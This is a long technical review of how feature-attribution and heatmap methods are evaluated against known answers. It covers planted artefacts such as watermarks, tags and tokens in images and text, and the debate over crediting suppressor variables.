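The ground truth must also include places where the artefact could have appeared but did not. Suppose that positive images have a watermark on the top edge and negative images have one on the bottom edge. A network can classify them perfectly by using only the top edge and predicting "negative" when there is no watermark there. A faithful heatmap of a negative image then highlights the empty top edge, which would count as a mistake if the ground truth contained only the visible watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore include every pixel that any version of the artefact could have changed. They call these pixels the joint effective region and compute the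 share of attribution that falls within it.

### Two earlier designs without a cap

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photo collection and pasted them into scenes from another. Ten kinds of object in ten kinds of scene gave 100,000 images. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, and expected a good method to assign the object more importance in the first network than in the second. They also trained scene classifiers on data in which every image in some scene classes contained a dog and no other images did. The dog should matter more to a classifier when fewer classes contain it.

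Zhou and colleagues object that the background always identifies the scene perfectly, so a scene classifier never needs the dog. Yang and Kim did check whether the network used it. When only bamboo forests had dogs, the network recognised 97% of bamboo forests with the dog and 78% without it. When every class had dogs, the figures were 95% and 93%. The dog evidently mattered more in the first case, which is all that Yang and Kim claim. But this deletion test has the usual weakness that the network had never seen a bamboo forest without a dog during training. It also doesn't measure how much credit the dog should get.

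Grad-CAM's heatmaps followed these changes closely, while Guided Backpropagation's showed the dog's edges throughout. In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene left the network's output almost unchanged. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still assigned much more importance to that area in over 80% of images. This is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems, because the heatmaps counted only positive scores. A patch with no net effect can contain some pixels that raise the output and others that lower it, and counting only the first kind makes the patch look important.

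Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed all birds in front of a sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network classified 97% of empty backgrounds correctly, so they took the background alone to be the correct attribution. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data, it was also highly accurate on the animals alone. The network can use either, so high accuracy on backgrounds does not show that it ignores the animal. Cutting a dog out of an image also leaves a hole whose shape reveals that a dog was there, as a bird-shaped hole can in ROAR.

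The scores in that study depended heavily on the answer key. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with two keys, using an index of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. The first key gave full weight to the background and none to the animal. The second was the first multiplied by the method's own heatmap for the background alone. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of an image, scored 0.075 against the first and 0.98 against the second. All 15 methods scored high against the second key, from 0.78 to 0.98, but this is weak evidence of correctness because that key mainly tests whether a method treats a background the same way with and without an animal in front of it.

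### A hundred bird classifiers

For their own image experiments, Zhou and colleagues chose pairs of bird species that a network tends to confuse, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, and collected 1,200 photographs of each species. They wanted to imitate a case where a network seems superhuman at a hard task because an artefact has leaked into the data. They used five artefacts: blur around the edge of the picture, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe with random pixels, and a watermark with the letters "IMG" and four digits.

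They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on a random pair of species and a random artefact. They set r to 0.5 and added the artefact only to the positive images. In 70% of the runs, the network exceeded 95% accuracy. They tested five methods on these more accurate networks: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. Since the artefact was the only useful information, they expected its region to receive an attribution share close to 1, whatever the region's size.

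No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its credit in the region when the region covered 40% of the image. An even spread would have placed 40% there. Per pixel, SHAP gave the region a little over three times as much credit as the rest of the image. But the other 31% of the credit went to places that, according to the answer key, had nothing to do with the label.

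Expecting a share of exactly 1 may be too strict. Accuracy depends only on the network's decisions, but an attribution explains a score, and the bird could change the score slightly without changing the decision. With the dimmed centre, the surrounding pixels could also affect the score. They are unrelated to the label, but their brightness can help the network tell the artefact from a dark bird at dusk. Surrounding pixels are less useful for recognising the watermark, whose letters look much the same on any photograph. Accuracy above the cap therefore proves that the network used the artefact, but not that it used nothing else.

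The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the networks predict "negative" by default unless they detect the watermark. LIME can blank out a watermark but can hardly create one. In a hospital, this would make heatmaps less reliable for healthy patients than for sick ones, even when the same artefact determines both predictions.

Two further experiments varied how much the artefact mattered and how easy it was to see. During training, accuracy can rise only if the network relies more on the artefact, so the artefact's share of the attribution should rise too. It did for SHAP on watermarks, but the trend was slight or noisy for other combinations of method and artefact. Zhou and colleagues also trained 100 networks on artefacts at five levels of visibility, such as watermarks in font sizes from 7 to 15 pixels. A good method should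 find a faint artefact as readily as an obvious one if the network uses both. People need a heatmap for the faint ones because they can spot a large watermark unaided. SHAP found larger watermarks more easily, and the other combinations showed no consistent pattern.

### When the bird still counts

Coin-flip labels make the correct attribution clear, but they also make the task artificial, since a real network usually has both a shortcut and genuine evidence. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained another 120 networks with r between 0.5 and 1. When r is above 0.5, the bird carries some information again, so the correct share of attribution is no longer obvious. They used Shapley values to set a lower limit for that share.

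The two players are the artefact region M and the original content O, and the payout is accuracy. Let a(M) be the accuracy when the network has only M to go on, and likewise for the other combinations. The Shapley value of M, again an average over the two possible orders, is

v(M) = ½ × [a(M) − a(nothing) + a(M and O) − a(O)].

Take r = 0.7 and a network that is always right. With nothing to go on, accuracy is 0.5. With the artefact it is 1, whether or not the bird is available, and with the bird alone it is at most 0.7. So

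v(M) ≥ ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.7)] = 0.4.

Together the two players raise accuracy by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1, and the artefact should get at least 0.4 of that, or 80% of the credit. For a perfect network, this minimum share is 1.5 − r, which falls from 100% at r = 0.5 to 50% at r = 1.

For watermarks, SHAP's share fell as r rose, as expected. The gradient also stayed within the permitted range, but only for images with the watermark. Neither pattern appeared for the other artefacts, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

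This limit is weaker evidence than the accuracy cap. Zhou and colleagues define a(M) using the accuracy the network would have if it could not distinguish two images with the same artefact region. Because the artefact always matches the label, this is full accuracy, even for a network that never uses the artefact. At r = 1, a network could rely entirely on the bird, and the artefact would still get half the credit under the formula. The version of the Shapley value that gives credit to an unused copy of a feature has the same problem. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the result is counter-intuitive and leave open whether the definition is reasonable. A heatmap that falls outside the range at r = 0.9 may therefore be right, whereas at r = 0.5 there is much less doubt that it is wrong.

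### Artefacts that the user does not expect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether heatmaps help an evaluator who, unlike the evaluator in the tests above, doesn't know where to look. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, always tied to one class. To confirm that a network relied on the artefact, they added it to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of the images switched to the tied class, and normal if fewer than 10% did so for any of the three artefacts. Unlike the accuracy cap, this test does not require scrambling the labels. It shows that the artefact can determine the predicted class, but not that the network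 ignores everything else.

They then compared heatmaps in three situations, with the same index of visual similarity as in their 2020 paper. They regarded scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the networks estimated bone age:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
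|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious against normal network, images without tags (high means no warning) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone (high means a false alarm) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row is fairly encouraging, but the third weakens much of that result because heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as much when the network did not rely on it. A bright tag is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut. Guided Backpropagation has the best score in the first row and the worst in the other two. This fits the earlier finding that its heatmaps resemble an edge detector's output, since a printed tag has many sharp edges. No method was reliable on the blurred background, which has few sharp edges.

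The second row is harder to interpret. Three of the four methods gave clearly different heatmaps for the two networks even when the image had no tag, but a user normally has only one network and so cannot compare. A reply to the paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), found that explanations often contain information about an artefact the user does not know of. A program trained to tell the two kinds of network apart could extract this information, but people often could not see it.

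Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and asked how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. They warned some participants about possible artefacts. For the spurious network, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not people had been warned. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the network, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user names, such as "tag". In the 2020 study, which had 54 participants, people shown heatmaps also did not firmly reject a network that relied on backgrounds.

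Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a heatmap can confirm that a network relies on a visible artefact if the user already suspects it does. But a user who suspects this can test for it without a heatmap, as the researchers did to establish that their network relied on the artefact.

### Two little words in a beer review

Artefacts are convenient to plant in text because words have clear boundaries. Zhou and colleagues took 12,000 beer reviews and gave them random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive, and to "a" in reviews labelled negative, so these articles were the only words with information about the label. They trained a network with an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight when it combines the words into a summary of the review. Many researchers have treated these weights as attributions.

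The network was more than 97% accurate. The articles made up 7.9% of all words and received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than an even share. Over 11 training runs, their share of the attention averaged 10.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. One reason may be that the network passes information between neighbouring words before it computes the weights. By then the word after "the" can also carry information about which article came before it, so the network may be able to use information from almost any position. The attention weights could then be useless as scores for words even if they accurately record what the last layer does.

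Zhou and colleagues then made only the articles in one half of each review informative. In the other half, all the articles were either "a" or "the" at random. The first network trained with informative first halves put all its attention on the informative articles, so someone who trained only one network could have reported a success. Over 11 runs, however, those articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. With informative second halves, the uninformative articles got about as much attention as the informative ones.

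Rationale models, in which a selector picks some of the words and a classifier receives only those, did much better. Zhou and colleagues trained two variants to select between 7% and 15% of the words. Nearly all the models selected almost only articles until none were left. The exception was one variant at the lowest rate, which tended to select the first few words of every review. When only the articles in one half of the review were informative, the models still selected almost only articles, but they included useless ones and missed some useful ones, especially the variant trained by reinforcement learning. The classifier cannot use a word it never receives, a guarantee no heatmap offers. However, it may ignore some of the words it does receive, and the approach cannot explain a network already trained in the ordinary way.

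### Planted tokens and the choice of method

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept more of the original task. They added 20% more examples to three text collections, each a copy of a real text with one or two invented tokens inserted at random positions. These tokens alone determined the label. In the first and simplest case, one token gave the label. In the second, that token counted only if another token was also present. In the third, two tokens always appeared together and their order gave the label. Combinations of tokens also act as shortcuts in real data. For example, classifiers of film reviews learn to ignore the rest of the text when it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10".

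On a test set where every text had the planted tokens, networks trained on data with these tokens were at least 99.7% accurate. Networks trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts helped predict the label. This setup works like Zhou and colleagues' cap at r = 0.5, except that the network also learns the real task. Its accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

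The score is precision, the fraction of the top one or two words that are planted tokens, with the cutoff depending on how many tokens were planted. The following results are for film reviews, using BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM (an older design that reads text in sequence).

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
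|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients (all-zero baseline) | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LIME (3,000 altered copies) | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

On BERT, the simplest method clearly outperforms the other three. On the LSTM, it identifies a single planted token perfectly but finds only about half of the planted tokens when there are two. Someone who tested only single tokens on an LSTM would have concluded that all four methods work.

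Settings that papers often mention only in passing mattered as much as the method. A network represents each word as a long list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which has to be condensed into one score. The results above used the list's length as a vector (its L2 norm). Using the mean instead, in which positive and negative entries cancel, reduced precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all the tests. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group had found single-token shortcuts only 12–13% of the time. For Integrated Gradients on BERT, precision on single tokens in film reviews was 0.59 with an all-zero baseline, 0.99 with BERT's mask token and 0.28 with its padding token. Each result comes from one training run, which makes small differences unreliable, but the differences here are large.

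### Larger language models

Planted answers have not become standard for evaluating attributions in large language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compared token attributions on six models and seven prompts. It scored them with deletion, infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so its rankings depend on the same choices as those from other deletion tests.

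Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names as a subtler artefact than an invented token. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 model that is small by current standards, to classify film reviews, and inserted one actor's name into a few positive training reviews and another's into a few negative ones. Changing about 72 of the 24,862 training reviews was enough to affect the model's predictions. Inserting the name planted in negative reviews into positive ones lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%, and inserting the name planted in positive reviews into negative ones lowered accuracy on them from 70% to 33%.

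They then took 1,000 positive reviews, made one version of each with the bad actor and another with a random name, and measured how well the name's score separated the two versions. LIME did better than Integrated Gradients. A new method, head-based token attribution, matched LIME on one measure and beat it on another, with a single run of the model instead of 3,000. It finds the attention heads (components that move information between words) that push the output towards a label, and traces their effect back to the words. Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same shortcuts, so the test favoured it. The rest of the review also still affected the model's output, so nobody knows how much of that output should be attributed to the name, only that it should be more than for a random name.

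Planting the evidence in the prompt is easier with larger models. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024), Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues gave six models of 2 to 27 billion parameters a series of examples that fit two rules, plus one that settles which is right. For instance, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number. Then "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", which rules out doubling. The models had been fine-tuned on the tasks, and the researchers kept only the questions the models answered correctly. An attribution method passes if it gives the decisive example the highest score, or one of the two highest, since a model must compare that example with at least one other.

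Erasing each example in turn generally worked best. Ye and colleagues recognise that this was almost guaranteed, because they chose the decisive example so that nobody could solve the task without it. The more informative result is that the size of the gradient often beat Integrated Gradients, much as it did on BERT. No method was reliable across tasks and models, and some often failed on a task that required only looking up a value in the prompt. Gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models, which is discouraging because current models are much larger still. Asking the model which example had been most informative worked better on larger models.

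The reverse test plants something irrelevant. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) inserts noise into a model's input and keeps only the cases in which the output stays the same. The noise should then get a score near zero. This needs no training, so it suits models that researchers cannot alter. But a method that gave every word a score of zero would pass, even though it would miss every real shortcut. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses grammar instead of planted artefacts. Its dataset consists of real sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject, annotated with the words that should matter. These annotations record what determines the verb in English, so they would be wrong for a model that guesses the verb from some other word.

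### From watermarks to lungs

Most planted artefacts are simple and confined to a small area, but much of the evidence in natural data is complex and spread out. For example, lung disease can slightly change the texture of both lungs, so a radiologist could not outline the pixels that count. Yang and Kim acknowledge that a method that does well on their images may not do well on real ones, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones.

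That argument assumes that what is easy for a network to detect is also easy to explain, which isn't always true. A network can easily notice that a watermark is missing, but it is hard to show an absence on a heatmap. LIME divides a picture into patches of similar colour, and a faint stripe may cut across them. Grad-CAM's cells are too coarse to trace letters. Either method might do better on a whole bird than on these artefacts, so failure on a stripe is a reason to suspect a method but doesn't prove that it fails in general.

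Success in one test carries over to others even less well. Methods that highlighted a tag were unreliable on a blurred background. When one token was planted in film reviews, the gradient always found it in an LSTM, but when two were planted, it found only about half of them. For pairs, it was the best method on BERT but not on the LSTM. All of these changes are smaller than the change from a watermark to diseased lung tissue. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warned that such evaluations might not transfer to real use, and called for a collection of varied decoy datasets and faulty models. Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to plant more realistic features than stripes and watermarks.

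They also recommend a dry run before relying on heatmaps. The developers of the cancer detector could scramble the labels of their own X-rays, add a small mark to the images in one class, train the same type of network and check whether the heatmaps highlight the mark. If they don't, the developers have little reason to expect heatmaps to highlight a timestamp. If they do, the developers should repeat the test on a network that does not use the mark, because Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps often highlight a tag even when the network does not use it.

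## Shapes hidden in correlated noise, and the dispute over suppressor variables

Features in natural images are rarely independent of each other, unlike a watermark pasted onto a photograph, which is independent of the pixels around it. The brightness of a face depends on light that also falls on the wall behind it. A network can therefore use the wall to correct for the lighting, even though the wall carries no information about whose face it is. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, object that most benchmarks with known answers leave out such correlations. Their own benchmark includes them and bears on a wider dispute about whether it is a mistake for an explanation method to highlight the wall.

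### Two shapes, four tasks and three backgrounds

Each XAI-TRIS dataset contains 40,000 grey images of 64 by 64 pixels, which a model has to sort into two classes. The classes depend on a T and an L, each made of four square blocks like the pieces in the game Tetris. There are four tasks:

- **Linear:** one class has a T near the top-left corner and the other has an L near the bottom-right corner. The shape's values are simply added to the background.
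- **Multiplicative:** the shapes are in the same places, but they scale the background's values instead of adding to them.
- **Moved and rotated:** the T or the L can be anywhere in the image, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR:** every image has both shapes, and each shape either raises or lowers the pixel values beneath it. In one class the two shapes do the same thing, and in the other they do opposite things.

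Each task comes with three backgrounds: white noise, in which all pixels are independent; smoothed noise, in which nearby pixels have similar values; and photographs from ImageNet. Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on all four tasks, and a linear model on the linear task. They adjusted the strength of the shapes until average accuracy was at least 80%.

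They then ran 16 attribution methods on test images that the models had classified correctly. For comparison, they added four maps that ignore the model: two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace), random values, and the image itself.

The ground-truth pixels are those the shape covers. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, they include the locations of both shapes, because an empty top-left corner is as informative as an L at the bottom right. Zhou and colleagues included the locations of absent watermarks for the same reason.

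The three scores are the attribution share, precision among the top-scored pixels (taking as many pixels as the shape covers), and a score based on the earth mover's distance. This last score measures the least work needed to move the heatmap's attribution into the shape, so it penalises attribution just outside the shape less than attribution far from it. A network may need only part of a shape, and the attribution share does not penalise a heatmap for highlighting only that part.

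No method was best overall. Scores were lower on smoothed backgrounds than on white noise in most cases, most clearly for the attribution share in the moved-and-rotated task. On these backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in both that task and XOR. Scores also depended on the network, even when both networks classified well. Heatmaps of the convolutional network did better when the shapes moved, and those of the fully connected network did relatively better when the shapes stayed in place.

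Clark and colleagues usually changed the strength of the shape along with the background, so some of the drop in scores may come from fainter shapes. In the multiplicative task, the setting that controls shape strength was 0.64 on white noise and 0.04 on smoothed noise. It was the same on both backgrounds only in the XOR task.

The edge filter did well because the shape is the only thing with sharp edges on a smooth background. The attribution methods often missed shapes that this simple filter could find, which counts against them. However, missing a shape is a failure to explain the network only if the network was not using the background.

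### A useful feature with no relation to the label

On a smoothed background, a pixel just outside the shape has almost the same noise as a pixel just inside it. A network can subtract the outside pixel from the inside one to cancel most of the noise, which makes the shape easier to detect. Statisticians call the outside pixel a suppressor variable.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose level is

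G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. Breakfast size is unrelated to diabetes in this example, but it helps the doctor interpret the glucose level. A reading of 129 is what one would expect from a patient with diabetes who ate 10 grams, and also from a healthy patient who ate 110 grams.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features. The label Y is −1 or 1 with equal chance, and

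X₁ = Y + N₁,  X₂ = N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are correlated noise with a normal distribution. In one of their settings, the variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8. The covariance of the noise is then 0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.506.

A linear model can subtract some multiple b of X₂ from X₁, which leaves

X₁ − bX₂ = Y + (N₁ − bN₂).

The best b minimizes the variance of the remaining noise, 0.8 − 2b × 0.506 + 0.5b², which gives b = 0.506/0.5 ≈ 1.012. The best weights are therefore proportional to (1, −1.012), or about (0.70, −0.71) when scaled to unit length. The feature unrelated to the label gets the slightly larger weight in absolute value.

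The normal distribution also gives the accuracy of the model with and without X₂:

| What the model receives | Variance of the remaining noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.288 | 96.9% |
| X₁, with X₂ set to its average of 0 | 0.8 | 86.8% |
| X₁, with X₂ shuffled between cases | 1.312 | 80.9% |
| X₂ alone | no signal | 50% |

Deleting X₂ lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, so a deletion test gives a higher score to a method that highlights it. Retraining, as in ROAR, doesn't change this, because the best model that uses only X₁ also reaches just 86.8%. Shuffling X₂ lowers accuracy even more, because the model then subtracts another case's noise.

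Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for many attribution methods on this problem. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all give X₂ a non-zero score.

Comparing 0.71 with 0.70 can mislead, because weights depend on units. Rescaling both features to the same spread gives X₁ nearly twice the weight of X₂, but no change of units brings the weight of X₂ to zero.

### The case against crediting suppressors

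Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard giving credit to X₂ as a serious fault because of what people use explanations for. They list three purposes: finding and correcting faults in models and data, making scientific discoveries, and identifying what to change to get a different outcome. They argue that all three require knowledge of how the data were generated, which current attribution methods do not provide.

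They propose a minimum requirement called the statistical association property, which a method has if it gives non-zero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the label. A method that credits X₂ lacks this property. A researcher who used such a method to look for causes of diabetes might investigate breakfast even though it has no statistical association with the disease.

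The requirement also applies to linear models, which people often call interpretable because anyone can read the weights. Weights of 1 and 1 can mean that a model is combining two independent pieces of evidence or that it is using one feature to cancel the noise in another, and nobody can tell which from the weights alone. Haufe and colleagues reject deletion tests as a substitute for correctness because the tests, like the methods they are supposed to judge, cannot distinguish these two cases.

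They trace these problems to a habit of inventing an algorithm first and looking for uses afterwards. They would replace it with six steps:

1. Find out what information users and other affected people need in a particular case.
2. Turn those needs into formal requirements and a precisely stated problem.
3. Design a method to solve that problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
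5. Test it on suitable data with known answers.
6. Improve secondary qualities such as robustness.

The call for precisely defined problems is convincing whatever one thinks of suppressors. The statistical association property is weaker than it may sound. A program that ignored the model and correlated each feature with the label would satisfy it, and so would a method that gave every feature a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues present it as necessary but not sufficient.

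The property can also be too strict. In the XOR task, each shape raises pixel values in half of the images of either class, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Applied one pixel at a time, the property would rule out credit for the shapes that determine the label. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also counting features that are linked to the label "by construction". Martin and Haufe acknowledge the general problem and argue that a complete method has to consider features in combination.

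### The case for crediting them

The model in the example computes 0.70 × X₁ − 0.71 × X₂. An explanation that gives X₂ a score of zero leaves out half of this formula. Zhou and colleagues' minimum requirement was that a method must not highlight features the model does not use. This model uses X₂, so highlighting it does not violate that requirement.

The dependence can matter in practice. Suppose a hospital uses the model with equipment whose noise has a correlation of −0.8 instead of 0.8. Subtracting X₂ now adds to the noise, and accuracy falls to about 74%, compared with 86.8% for a model that never used X₂. A developer who had seen a score of zero for X₂ would have had no reason to check it.

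Dependence on a suppressor is not always so harmful. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that networks trained on images with watermarks in a balanced setting did equally well on images without them. But a developer needs to know about the dependence before testing whether it is harmful.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) distinguish features that influence the model's decision from features that are statistically related to the label. In their two-feature example, both features influence the decision, but only one is related to the label. They acknowledge that most attribution methods aim to find features that influence the decision, yet they score the methods on finding features related to the label. A defender of LIME or SHAP can fairly object that this penalizes a method for correctly identifying a feature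 the model uses.

Haufe and colleagues reasonably reply that users rarely ask only the first question. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, a regulator wants to know whether the model treats sex as evidence of ability or uses it to correct another measurement for a difference between the sexes. A high attribution score for sex is consistent with either. Similarly, *Feature salience* points out that a highlighted watermark may be a suppressor rather than a shortcut, and that one cannot tell which from attributions alone.

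This is a strong argument against reading a high score as proof of bias. It does not show that the score should be zero, because a regulator who saw a zero would not ask about sex. In the same paper, Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may want to find unused features and remove them. A method that hid a suppressor would be harmful for that purpose.

People have had a similar argument for years over whether Shapley values should credit an unused copy of a feature. They call the version that does "true to the data" and the version that does not "true to the model". *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither is right in general and the choice depends on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the question controversial. But choosing between the two versions does not settle the dispute over suppressors,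 because both credit X₂ under Wilming and colleagues' formulas.

### Changing the breakfast or changing the record

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to change a feature. Haufe and colleagues illustrate this with a second example, X₁ = Y − X₂, where X₂ is again independent of Y. The best model adds the two features, which recovers the label Y exactly.

If Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, then X₁ = −2 and the output is 1. If somebody replaces the 3 with a 4 in the input, the output rises to 2. But if X₂ itself rises to 4 in the world, X₁ falls to −3 and the output is still 1. Haufe and colleagues mean the second kind of change when they write that the model is invariant to X₂, and they question what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature.

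*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends the first kind. It distinguishes the true features of an object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The numbers cause the output regardless of how the true features affect one another, so it makes sense to change one number and leave the others alone. Another advantage is that nobody needs to know how the world works to compute the explanation.

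Both calculations are correct, and both kinds of change occur in a clinic. When a patient eats a larger breakfast, their glucose also rises, so a good model's estimate of diabetes risk stays about the same. If a nurse types 110 grams instead of 10, the glucose reading does not change, and the model may miss the disease. An explanation should credit breakfast if it is meant to warn about typing errors, but not if it is meant to tell the patient what affects the risk of diabetes.

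Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, is designed for questions about the world. It sets the other features by intervention, which cuts them off from their usual causes, whereas ordinary Shapley values use their observed values. Breakfast then receives zero attribution, and the information it provides is attributed to glucose instead.

Ordinary Shapley values can also give a feature's effect the wrong sign. In another simulated example, a high body-mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values make it look protective. cc-Shapley gives the correct sign.

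The method needs a causal diagram of the data, which people seldom have, and it doesn't suit raw images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning. It also fits new predictors to the data for each combination of features. The result describes how features relate to the label, so it would not reveal that a particular hospital's model had learned to rely on a timestamp.

### Patterns instead of weights

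Other researchers have looked for explanations of a given model that leave out suppressors. An approach that Haufe and colleagues introduced in 2014 replaces each weight in a linear model with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. They call the result an activation pattern. For the model with weights 0.70 and −0.71, the covariance is about 0.91 for X₁. For X₂ it is

0.70 × 0.506 − 0.71 × 0.5 ≈ 0,

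and exactly 0 without rounding. The model has removed everything that its output had in common with X₂, so no covariance is left.

This solves the problem of suppressors but creates another. An unused copy of a feature has the same covariance with the output as the original, so the pattern gives both equal credit. The radiologist therefore can't tell from patterns whether the network uses the tumour or the timestamp, and patterns can fail Zhou and colleagues' minimum requirement.

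Extending patterns beyond linear models has been difficult. On XAI-TRIS, two earlier extensions to neural networks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, did well on the linear task and best of all on XOR, where both shapes have fixed positions. They did worse when the positions varied. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) introduces PatternGAM, which extends the idea to models that add up a separate curve for each feature.

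Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose PatternLocal, a method for explaining single predictions. It first fits a linear model around the input, as LIME does, then measures how each feature varies with that model's output across nearby training examples.

One example uses three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent. The label is the sign of s₁ × s₂, so the best model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The gradient with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂, which is rarely zero, and LIME and SHAP also credit x₃. PatternLocal reduces x₃'s score almost to zero.

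The proof that the score vanishes uses covariances from the whole dataset, so it holds for a wide neighbourhood. In a very narrow one, the features vary almost independently, and PatternLocal falls back to the linear model's weights, including the suppressor's. As in XOR, neither x₁ nor x₂ in this example is associated with the label by itself, but PatternLocal correctly credits both.

On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods in the XOR and moved-and-rotated tasks. But with moving shapes on smoothed noise, it did no better than the edge filters, and sometimes worse. The filters failed on artificial brain lesions, which lack clear edges, and PatternLocal matched the lesions better.

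Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings against the known answers, separately for each dataset and each strength of the shapes. This makes the comparison fair, but a user with an ordinary dataset has no known answers to tune against and may get worse results. PatternLocal also needs training examples that resemble the input and line up with it, which is more realistic for brain scans than for everyday photographs.

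### Brain lesions, gendered sentences and busy pictures

The artificial lesions come from *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023), which adds them to scans of healthy brains. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *EXACT*. Each image has three to five lesions, either all rounded or all irregular, and the network has to tell which. The lesions are multiplied with the brain tissue underneath, so the tissue partly shows through. A network can use the surrounding tissue to estimate the tissue under a lesion and remove its effect, which makes the surrounding tissue a suppressor. Heatmaps matched the lesions better when more of the network's layers were pre-trained on other images, or when the network was pre-trained on similar brain scans.

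A newer dataset makes the lesions more realistic. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) uses a diffusion model to draw a lesion inside a chosen region of a healthy scan. A final blending step keeps every pixel outside the region identical to the original, so the location of the change is certain. However, a network may still use pixels outside the region by comparing the lesion with its surroundings.

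*GECOBench* (2024) applies the idea to text. Every sentence appears in a male, a female and a non-binary version, so the words that differ between versions are the correct answer for a gender classifier. The benchmark uses BERT, which was pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. If BERT associates "nurse" with women, it may use that word even though it is equally common in every class of the new dataset. A faithful attribution would highlight "nurse" and score lower. *GECOBench* tests whether such bias affects the scores, and whether this depends on which of BERT's layers are retrained.

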